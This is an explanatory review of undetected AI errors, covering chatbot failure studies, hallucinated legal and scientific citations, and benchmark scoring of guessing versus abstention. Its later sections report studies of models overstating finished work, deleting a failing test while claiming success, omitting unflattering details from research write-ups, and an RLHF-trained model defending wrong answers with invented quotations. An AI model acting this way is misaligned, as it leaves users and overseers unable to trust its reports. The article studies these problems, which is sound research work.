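The conversations come from WildChat, a public archive. Its users got free access to ChatGPT and in return let researchers publish their conversations anonymously.

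Potts and Sudhof used newer and stronger language models to label the conversations in two stages. First, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each checked for dozens of signals, such as a factual error by the chatbot or a user repeating a request. Opus 4.6 then used these signals to classify each conversation by whether it had failed, whether the failure was visible, and what type it was.

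Three types of invisible failure were by far the most common. In a "confidence trap", the chatbot firmly gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it, as in the parcel story. In a "silent mismatch", the chatbot gives a plausible answer to the wrong question. For example, a man who asks how to cancel his gym membership might get a well-written request to pause it. In a "walkaway", the user stops writing although the problem is unsolved.

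The labels are less reliable than the highest agreement figure suggests. Labellers who saw only the list of signals agreed on 94% of the failure labels, while those who saw only the conversation agreed on 86%. After correcting for chance agreement, the scores were 0.84 and 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The higher score mostly shows that labellers draw the same conclusions from the same list, and the list could be wrong. For walkaways, the most common type, labellers who saw only the conversation agreed just 49% of the time, with a corrected score of 0.16.

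The failure rate also depends on the definition of failure. An earlier version of the paper counted only conversations that a model had marked as missing the user's goal, which gave a failure rate of 18%. The current definition of an invisible failure includes any answer that is "wrong, off-target, or inadequate", so a 100-word summary for someone who asked for 50 words could count the same as a wrong drug dose. The share of failures that were invisible barely changed between the two versions (78% and 79%), but walkaways went from about 6% of cases to the most common type.

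### What a user's silence means

Some silent users notice the failure and simply leave, but the labels still count them as walkaways, and so as invisible failures.

Many users also had little opportunity to complain. In the sample for the earlier version, 63.5% of conversations had only one user message and one reply. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations where the user wrote more than once, the share of failures that were invisible fell from 79% to 50%.

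Among the ten most common subjects, software development was most strongly linked to visible failures, probably because a mistake is obvious when a program doesn't run and programmers tend to report it to the chatbot.

Many silent users probably believed what they read, since people in the film experiments copied nearly every wrong answer they saw. But the logs don't show what users did next, or what they would have done without ChatGPT. A student who accepts a wrong date for a battle, for example, may not have known the date beforehand. The logs therefore show how often users don't complain about apparent errors, but not how often those errors misled anyone or made a result worse.

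### The same questions on newer models

The models in the archive are old, so Potts and Sudhof had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the messages from 2,000 of its single-message conversations. The newer models failed less than 10% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the original answers. Opus 4.6 was also one of the labellers and may have overlooked mistakes it tends to make itself, but that probably explains only part of such a large drop.

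Most of the remaining failures were still invisible. This is little evidence of how users behave, because the researchers generated the new answers and no user read them, so none could have objected.

The changes in the models' behavior are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to ask a needed question in 21.7% of its answers, compared with 39.5% of the original answers. That should help people who leave out something important, like the man with the sore calf. But Sonnet gave users more than they had asked for in 27.9% of its answers, up from 17.2%, and longer answers take more time to check.

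### Skilled users and visible failures

More skilled users seem to have more failures but notice a larger share of them. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analyses 26,958 conversations from an extended version of the archive, which runs to mid-2025. A language model rated how skilfully the user worked with the chatbot in each conversation.

They first set aside 22% of the sample, which came from two unusual sources. One was a recipe for writing image prompts that went viral in 2023 and seldom worked well. The other was apparently an automated program in a video game's chat group. The original 100,000 conversations probably also include many of the image prompts, which may have raised the failure rate for that set.

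| | Least skilled users | Most skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Failures that were invisible | 85.6% | 22.1% |
| Failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |
| Failures that were mixed | about 2% | about 19% |

The most skilled users attempted harder tasks, with an average difficulty of 3.1 out of 5 compared with 1.5 for the least skilled, which helps explain why they had more failures. Unnoticed failures were no less common among them, with invisible and mixed failures together affecting about 26% of their conversations, compared with about 21% for the least skilled.

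In a statistical model that adjusts for task difficulty and conversation length, skill does go with more success. But conversations often get long because the chatbot keeps failing, so adjusting for length could distort the comparison.

The ratings of skill are also hard to separate from the results. The rating model counted questioning an answer and refining a request as signs of skill, but those actions also make failures visible. A user who gets a good answer straight away has no reason to do either, so she may look unskilled. Potts and Sudhof sensibly advise people to question what a chatbot tells them, but only an experiment could show how much this helps.

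### Invented citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known court case about AI errors, a federal judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to stop other lawyers from making the same mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he called that expectation naive.

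In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting court cases in which filings contained AI hallucinations. His database held 206 cases in July of that year (NPR, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves.

The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. But courts often rule months after a filing, so the count lags behind what lawyers are doing now. It also depends on how much time Charlotin can spend on it. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* quotes him calling the work "a bit too much" when he was adding five or six cases a day.

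### From ChatGPT to a fine

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a patent dispute, invented citations got past several lawyers. The US District Court for the District of Kansas described in detail what each lawyer did.

Lexos had sued Overstock over patents for changing the look of a cursor on a website. Lexos's technical expert left out part of the agreed definition of "cursor image". In June 2025 Overstock asked the court to exclude his evidence, arguing that Lexos could not prove its case without him.

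One of Lexos's lawyers used ChatGPT to help research and write the response and did not check the citations it produced. Another received the draft on 7 July, the day it was due. He read the whole draft but checked none of the citations, because nothing about them caught his attention. The lawyer in charge of the case never looked at the draft.

The brief twice cited *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, a case that does not exist. The case number it gave belonged to a Social Security appeal that Julie Robinson, the judge reading the brief, had handled. The brief also attributed invented quotations to real decisions. It cited a real decision, *Liquid Dynamics*, as support for admitting experts who had used a partly wrong definition, but in that case the appeals court had approved excluding expert evidence that relied on a wrong definition.

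Overstock's lawyers found the errors and gave the court a table of them. Eight days later, Lexos asked to file a corrected version. Robinson refused to allow a "do-over", as Shapiro reports in *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief*. In February 2026 she ruled that all five lawyers who had signed the filings had broken the court's rules. According to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026), she fined the lawyer who had used ChatGPT $5,000, revoked his admission to the court, and fined two of the others $3,000 each.

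For that lawyer, ChatGPT's help was almost certainly worse than none. If it had crashed, he could have done the research himself or asked for more time, which the team never did. He was dealing with serious illness in his family, and people under such strain are probably the most likely to want help and to skip checking it.

Charlotin told AFP for *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that some lawyers who cite nonexistent cases still win because they were right about the law. But the other side has to pay its lawyers to search for those cases, and a New York judge quoted in the same article complained that such mistakes also waste the court's time.

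### Why opponents find the errors

A lawyer has a strong reason to look for mistakes in an opponent's brief and can check whether a case exists in only a few minutes. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a trademark dispute in which the opposing lawyers found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations.

Some errors are harder to find because the cases and the surrounding text look normal. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of what the courts had decided. Looking up the case name doesn't catch that kind of error, because the case is real. If better models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the number of entries in the database could fall faster than the number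 of errors.

Even a complete list of caught errors would not give an error rate. Charlotin writes that the database tracks fake citations only if they appear in court decisions. To calculate a rate, he would also need to know how many filings used AI and how many errors nobody caught. If people had used AI in a million filings and courts had caught half of those with false material, the 2,334 cases would imply false material in about one filing in 200. With ten million filings and nine-tenths of the bad ones caught, the rate would be about one in 4,000. The database also leaves out every brief in which AI found a real case that helped.

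The same problem affects comparisons between groups. In barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), 64% of the entries involve people without a lawyer and 18% involve lawyers. Lee warns that these figures do not show which group makes more mistakes. People without lawyers may use AI more often, or judges may check their filings more closely. Some entries are only suspected cases of AI use.

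### Invented references in scientific papers

Invented references in scientific papers are about as easy to check as invented court cases, but scientists don't have an opponent who gains from finding them. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to real publications. Typing errors and gaps in the databases leave some real references unmatched, so they measured how much the share of unmatched references had risen since language models came into wide use.

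Zhao and colleagues could estimate the rate of invented references because they checked references whether or not anyone had complained. By August 2025, about 0.3% of references in a sample of journal articles were probably invented, as were about 1.9% of those in a large collection of working papers, mostly in social science and law. Assuming that the trend up to August continued, they estimated a total of 146,932 invented references for 2025 across the four collections they studied.

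Existing checks stopped few of these references. An estimated 78.8% got past the moderators of arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before publication, although those moderators don't set out to check reference lists. Among biology papers later published in journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained even after editors and reviewers had read the papers.

An invented reference does not prove that a paper's conclusions are wrong, or that the paper would have been better without AI. The count also excludes real papers that don't support the claims attached to them, as with *Liquid Dynamics* in the Kansas brief. But the count suggests that many errors remain in fields where nobody has a reason to look for them, even when a simple search would expose them. A chatbot's answers to private questions get even less scrutiny, because usually only the user sees them.

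## Tests that score models for guessing and for declining to answer

When a chatbot says it doesn't know, its user can look elsewhere. Developers could therefore prevent many unnoticed errors by training models to decline questions they would probably get wrong. But most tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for declining, so a model that guesses tends to outscore an equally knowledgeable one that declines.

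### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with no information about someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it names a date and no chance if it says it doesn't know, so guessing is the slightly better policy.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

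The team, most of whom work at OpenAI, examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10. The grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair reply containing invented facts.

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests for only some of a model's false statements. In the first stage of training, a model learns from a large collection of text, but facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so it can't work out the ones it has rarely seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they calculate, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but developers who tune models for high test scores have a reason not to. This part of the argument is theoretical,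 since the team did not train models under different scoring rules to see whether they bluffed less.

### Taking points off for wrong answers

Examiners can discourage guessing with a penalty. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns it on average

p − k(1 − p)

This is more than zero, the score for abstaining, only when

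p > k / (1 + k)

If the penalty for a wrong answer, k, is 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If k is 3, it should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues start from the threshold, t, and set the penalty at t / (1 − t), which is the same formula rearranged. Their paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3, so the 2 is apparently a mistake.

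A hypothetical model has a 95% chance of correctly answering each of 40 questions, a 70% chance for each of another 30, and a 20% chance for each of the last 30. The table shows its expected scores if it answers all 100 questions or only those it is most likely to get right.

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Score, k = 0 | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 65 | 35 | 65 | 30 | −40 |
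| The surest 70 | 59 | 11 | 59 | 48 | 26 |
| The surest 40 | 38 | 2 | 38 | 36 | 32 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, but its best strategy changes with the penalty. With no penalty, it does best by answering every question. With k = 1 it should skip the last 30, and with k = 3 it should also skip the middle 30.

Examiners have penalized people for wrong answers for decades. Kalai and colleagues cite India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine, and earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates know the penalty before they start, and Kalai and colleagues want tests of models to state it in each question. If the penalty is hidden, a high one favors cautious models and a low one favors models that guess more. A model that knows the penalty can adjust how readily it answers, so one model could score best at every penalty level. Examiners could also check whether a model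 adjusts properly. If it is told to answer only when it is more than 90% sure, it should answer fewer questions than when the threshold is 50%, and more than 90% of its answers should be right.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding these penalties to the main tests that developers already compete on. Specialised tests for false statements have existed for years, but a developer gains little from doing well on one if the caution that helps there lowers the model's scores on all the other tests.

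### Scoring stated confidence

A model can answer every question and give a probability that each answer is right, instead of choosing between answering and abstaining. Examiners then need what statisticians call a *proper scoring rule*, which gives a model its best expected score when it reports its actual estimate.

The best-known example is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. If the model states a probability q, it loses (1 − q)² points when it is right and q² when it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is p, its average loss is

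p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, and the second is zero only when q = p. A model with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.24 points on average if its stated confidence is 60%, and 0.33 if it is 90%.

A scoring rule can easily reward overconfidence by accident. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people to judge whether computer programs were correct. People who claimed to be certain earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong. Those who claimed to be 75% sure earned $4 or $2, and those who said 50% always earned $2. Someone who was 60% sure would therefore average $5.80 by claiming certainty and only $3.20 by claiming 75%. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people from answering 50%, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence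 figures as true probabilities.

A *risk–coverage curve* shows how much a model's error rate falls as it answers fewer questions. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The invented model has a risk of 35% at full coverage, 16% if it answers only the 70 questions it is most confident about, and 5% if it answers only the top 40. If its confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, its risk would stay at 35% however many questions it skipped. A hospital and a quiz website can choose different points on the curve, so nobody has to agree on k first.

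The curve depends only on how the model ranks its answers, so it misses inflated confidence figures that could mislead chatbot users. Suppose the invented model said it was 99% sure of the first group of answers, 98% sure of the second and 97% sure of the third. Its curve would not change, but a user who saw only an answer from the third group would think it was almost certainly right, when it had a 20% chance of being right. The Brier score would penalize those figures heavily.

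Some current tests collect a model's confidence but don't count it towards the main score. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, runs an exam called HLE-Diamond. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it asks models for an answer, an explanation and a confidence score, but the result it reports is the share of answers that are right.

### How AA-Omniscience works

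Artificial Analysis penalises wrong answers in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The first version had 6,000 questions in subjects such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The questions are meant to be so hard that only a specialist would know the answers, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models have no search engine and are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

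A language model marks each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The main score is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

so k is 1, and partly right answers count for nothing. Only three of the 36 models in the first round scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8.

The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is

wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

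The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of those it did not get right. It measures how often the model makes something up when it doesn't know the answer, but many readers take it for the share of all answers that are wrong. A newsletter article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, uses this definition and reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. The two figures add up to more than 100% because the second covers only the 46% of questions the model didn't get right. It answered 88% of those wrongly, or about 40% of all questions.

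A knowledgeable model can therefore have a high rate and few errors. If a model gets 95 of 100 questions right, gets four wrong and skips one, its rate is 80% (4 of the 5 it didn't get right). A model that gets 20 right, gets 16 wrong and skips 64 has a rate of only 20% (16 of 80), although it makes four times as many errors.

In October 2026 the company replaced the test with a harder version of 3,000 questions, so newer scores are not comparable with older ones. Hallucination rates on the new version vary widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was about 69%, judging by its other scores. By mid-November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, ranked first and second for the share of questions answered correctly,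 according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

The published scores are enough to work out how often some of these models were wrong. The table compares Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the highest main score in the October results, with Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
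| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Partly right or not attempted | about 37% | about 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Score with k = 0 | 59 | 68 |
| Score with k = 1 (the published score) | 54 | 46 |
| Score with k = 3 | about 45 | about 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly but gave wrong answers about four or five times as often. It would have scored higher than the other model with any k below about 0.5. The scores for k = 3 are unfair to both models in one respect, because neither was told that a wrong answer would lose three points. They might have skipped more questions if they had been.

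These figures are a poor guide to how often the models are wrong in ordinary use. The company picked questions that are hard for leading models, and most chatbots can search the web. But Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary scoring still rewards a model for guessing whenever its search finds nothing useful.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) calculates one of its hallucination rates differently, leaving abstentions out of the denominator. If AA-Omniscience did the same, Claude Fable 5.1's rate would fall from about 69% to around 24%.

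The hallucination rate can also rise when a model answers more questions correctly. If Claude Fable 5.1 skipped one fewer question in every 100 and got it right, its errors would make up 22 of the 31 questions it didn't answer correctly, instead of 22 of 32, and its rate would rise from 69% to 71%. In the company's overall ranking of models, accuracy on this test counts for 10% and the hallucination rate for 5%, so the higher rate would cancel out the credit for the extra right answer.

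### Too much guessing and too much caution

Developers can reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% on the older version of the test, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was four points higher.

But a model can also score well by declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would score zero, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 in the first round. The most cautious real model still attempted 42% of the questions. Caution alone improves the hallucination rate more easily than the main score. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate in September 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which is tiny by current standards and probably knew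 few of the answers. Gemini 4 Argon is far more capable, but it did not have one of the three best main scores in October, so it can't have got more than about 48% of the questions right.

How cautious a model should be depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues write that the penalty for a wrong answer should ideally reflect that harm, but that the harm varies with the problem, the product and the people using it. They settle for openly stating a confidence threshold for answering, even an arbitrary one.

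The penalty also treats an abstention as worth nothing, when its value depends on what the user does next. Suppose she copies any answer the model gives and works out her own if it declines. If her own chance of being right is h, her average score is p − k(1 − p) when the model answers and h − k(1 − h) when it doesn't. The difference is

(1 + k)(p − h)

so the model should answer whenever it is more likely than she is to be right, whatever the value of k. A wrong answer costs her the same whether it came from the model or from her. In the parcel story, the tracking page put h close to 100%, so the chatbot should have declined even if Thursday was a good guess. Someone who would otherwise pick one of four options at random gains from a model that is only 40% sure. A single test score can't tell both users which model to choose, and people may not react to an abstention as this calculation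 assumes.

### Getting easy questions right every time

Most test scores also come from one attempt at each question, which hides how unpredictable a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model looks at a picture and counts the coffee mugs at the front with no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants that have, for example, different names or a different layout.

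The Google researchers kept only questions that at least one of several slightly older models had gotten wrong. They also dropped any group if fewer than three out of four people could solve its original question. People working with pen and paper were right 91% of the time on the remaining originals.

| | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries in a group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
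| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

In the second column, a model gets credit for a group of four questions only if it answers each one correctly four times, for 16 right answers in all. The five best models averaged about 86% by this standard, compared with 96% to 98% on single tries. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

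If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97.8% of the time would get all 16 tries right only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. The standard is also hard for people to meet. Only 86 of the 136 original questions, or 63%, were solved by all four people, although these were four different people rather than one person trying four times.

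For users, the results on variants matter more than the totals. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a group of four questions, it usually failed on only one and got the other three right every time. So someone who has checked a chatbot's answer to one question can't assume it will answer a nearly identical one correctly.

Many of the errors were also small, which would make them hard to spot without redoing the task. A language model used to classify the failures labeled 40% of the wrong answers it examined as off by one or wrong in a single element, and a second classifier labeled 32% that way. The first classifier found some expression of doubt in 39% of the failures by Anthropic's models, 14% of those by Google's and 7% of those by OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models expressed doubt when they were right, so these figures don't show whether doubt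 was more common when the models were wrong.

People and models tended to struggle with different kinds of question. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people were good at. In the simple model of advice, a tool is more useful when it makes mistakes on different questions from its user. A person could catch many of the models' mistakes on pictures if she thought to look at the picture herself.

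Kelly and colleagues count a refusal on the exam as a failure because, they argue, no model should refuse such harmless tasks. Only Anthropic's models refused, because safety filters blocked some of their replies. Without those refusals, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% over 16 tries instead of 63.0%. Counting refusals as failures makes sense in an exam of questions that any model ought to manage, but a blocked reply then lowers the score as much as a plausible but wrong count.

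### Training on human approval

*The Polite Liar* attributes models' confident guessing to training on people's ratings. Wen and colleagues tested whether such training also makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, to answer questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The rewards during training came from a second model that imitated human ratings. People then had three minutes per answer to decide whether it was correct, with the story in front of them.

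In one version of the experiment, training raised the share of answers that people approved by 9.4 percentage points but did not make the model more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people approved 46.7% of its answers before and 70.2% after. In a second version, which used ratings collected for this particular task, approval of these wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented quotations from the story. In a similar experiment with computer programs, approval of wrong answers rose by about 18 points.

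Later work casts doubt on how far this applies to normal training. In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that gave the rewards was never given the stories. Because the model being trained seldom had enough information to find the right answer, and the reward model could not check it, a persuasive argument was the main thing left to reward.

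Chandna and colleagues repeated the first version with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, so most of the gain came from access to the full stories. They did not rerun the other two versions or the tests with people, and they accept that training on approval can give models an incentive to mislead. Wen's team defended the original design, arguing that real raters often have limited information too. On both accounts, the danger is greatest when raters can't tell whether an answer is right.

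The criticism concerns why the trained model became more persuasive, not whether people believed it. The model was about as accurate after training as before, and both versions answered every question, so an accuracy test would have given them about the same score, even with a penalty for wrong answers. Yet readers accepted far more of the trained version's mistakes than of the original's. AA-Omniscience has the same limitation, because it deducts one point for a wrong answer whether the model states it firmly or with so many doubts that any reader would look it up.

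## AI help with research that is hard to check

Examiners can score a model's answers because they already know the right ones. A researcher working on an open problem doesn't know the right answer, so she has to study the AI's answer to check it, which can take as long as doing the work herself. This matters a great deal in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend. Many people in the field expect AI to do much of this research, and some fear that its convincing mistakes would be more dangerous than having no AI help.

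### Proofs that looked right

In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Abram Demski (2025) describes asking language models for help with his alignment research. When he explained a technical problem and asked for a solution, he got a plausible-looking proof, but one of its steps relied on the claim it was supposed to prove. A crude example of this error is arguing that there is no largest prime because a larger prime always exists.

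Demski found these answers "worse than useless" and often stopped reading them, though he still used the models as a sounding board. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and he took even longer to find the holes in those from OpenAI's o1, so he lost more time on each wrong proof as the models improved. This is one researcher's experience with models that are now old, and newer ones are far better at mathematics. But a wrong proof still takes longer to reject when it looks more like a correct one.

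His larger worry is that the same thing could happen to a whole field. He builds on an argument by John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. Suppose a company has an AI that speeds up research, and asks it how to keep a much more powerful successor under control. The AI produces a plan that looks sound but isn't. Testing the plan by building the successor would risk the disaster the plan is meant to prevent, so the company believes it has solved the problem and goes ahead.

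One objection is that such an AI would give equally bad advice on making AI more powerful, so the company would never get that far. Demski answers that a company can quickly test whether a change immediately improves its model and discard the ideas that fail, but it would keep ideas that work at first and cause trouble later. He once watched a software developer call a new AI tool magic after trying a few simple examples, then lose nearly all enthusiasm within hours. He expects people to take months or years to notice the faults of more impressive systems.

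### Whether "I don't know" would help

A commenter on Demski's post replied that it hardly matters how an AI assistant fails to solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). The commenter argued that controlling a superintelligence is harder than building one, because builders can learn by trial and error, so people will be able to build it before they know how to control it. People would build it whether the assistant gave a convincing wrong answer or said "I don't know". The commenter added that some experts already wrongly believe they have solved the problem, without any AI having persuaded them.

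Demski accepted that his position depends partly on "I don't know" being much better than a convincing error. He wrote that if the leading companies don't care whether their own AI thinks it is safe to proceed, he agrees that sharing almost any insight that could make AI more capable is a bad idea.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how companies would react. Suppose 100 companies each ask an AI for a safety plan it cannot produce. If 40 would decide not to launch after hearing "I don't know", but only 10 would after getting a convincing wrong plan, then answering "I don't know" prevents 30 more unsafe launches. If all 100 would launch whatever the AI said, that answer prevents none.

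Demski wants safety researchers to work on making AI reason more reliably, even though he expects this to make AI more powerful too. Another commenter thought the benefit wouldn't justify this, because everything would move faster and people who want reasons for confidence can already find plenty. So even if abstention has some value, it may not be enough to justify the faster progress that would come with it.

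### Models that overstate their work

By 2026, complaints about wrong proofs had widened to include misleading reports of finished work. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that AI models often oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. He says he almost never sees a model volunteer that it may have done a job badly.

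In one case Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling several tasks at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed, because nothing they tested had changed. In its report, the model presented the leftover old code as a deliberate choice, for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it said it hadn't.

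The AI usually answered direct questions honestly, so a user can sometimes expose a hidden failure by asking, but only if she already suspects something. Greenblatt also had other AI models review the work. Their reviews helped, but they sometimes wrongly concluded from the original model's write-up that it had succeeded. They were more likely to catch cheating if he told them what kind to look for. He estimates that measures designed for his particular problems solved about 80% of one and half of another.

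These are Greenblatt's impressions, mostly from using Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually hard tasks with little supervision. He expects the problems to be rarer in ordinary programming. In April 2026 he gave about a 70% chance that they would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks about as hard to check as his own. But he thought they would very likely persist where experts disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it. He calls a future dominated by such work "Slopolis".

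Greenblatt mainly blames training that rewards work for looking good when graders can't tell whether it is good. Commenters on his essay distinguish this problem, in which a model may not try very hard, from a lack of ability, in which it tries but makes mistakes. One commenter thought that lack of ability could be the more serious danger because people already notice poor effort on easy tasks, whereas a model that tries and fails may produce a wrong solution that the model also rates as correct. Asking such a model whether it has finished would not help, and a scoring rule that rewards abstention would not help unless the model could predict, at least roughly, when it is likely to be wrong.

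Estimates of how often models misreport their work vary widely. Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files containing planted defects. The models left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the model either claimed a complete review in its final report or didn't mention the unread files, so about 55% of all runs ended in a misleading report. Models that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of models that had read everything.

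*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in only about 2% of 8,600 everyday programming sessions. In one, the AI said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one that kept failing. The lower figure counts only severe cases, and people chose the tasks for their own work. Both studies could compare what a model reported with a record of what it did. Such a record shows whether a model opened a file, but not whether its argument about an open problem is sound.

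### Tests on real research questions

Researchers have begun testing models on whole research projects. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a language model. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

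Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. The figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for slower training and left out improvements that the task didn't allow. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score more likely to occur by chance. For example, if a useless method scores 50 on average and typically varies by two points from run to run, the best of ten runs will score about 53.

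The models recognised in their notes that this would inflate their results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described methods in detail without making clear that these methods had little effect or came from existing work. Owen and Bye had to check every result, which they say makes AI less useful for research.

Two newer models had probably learned the human method in training but still failed to match it. The better one, GPT-6 Astra, rebuilt part of the method without citing the source.

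In the second test, the AI reported its failures much more openly. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main questions from two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the kind of data in a table has changed. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for each question. Each paper's authors then graded the result as they would a conference submission. One scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

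The model handled all the engineering, such as running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken machines. But it gave up its most promising ideas after small, weak tests. In the project on tables, it tried a few ways of detecting a change and, when they failed, concluded that no method of that kind could work. The human reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap".

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the model had hidden or misrepresented experiments in its final papers. It dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Copies of the model working on parts of the project misreported results five times, but the copy in charge caught all five. The model's reviews of its own drafts never recommended acceptance, so anyone who read them would have known that the papers were weak. However, a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

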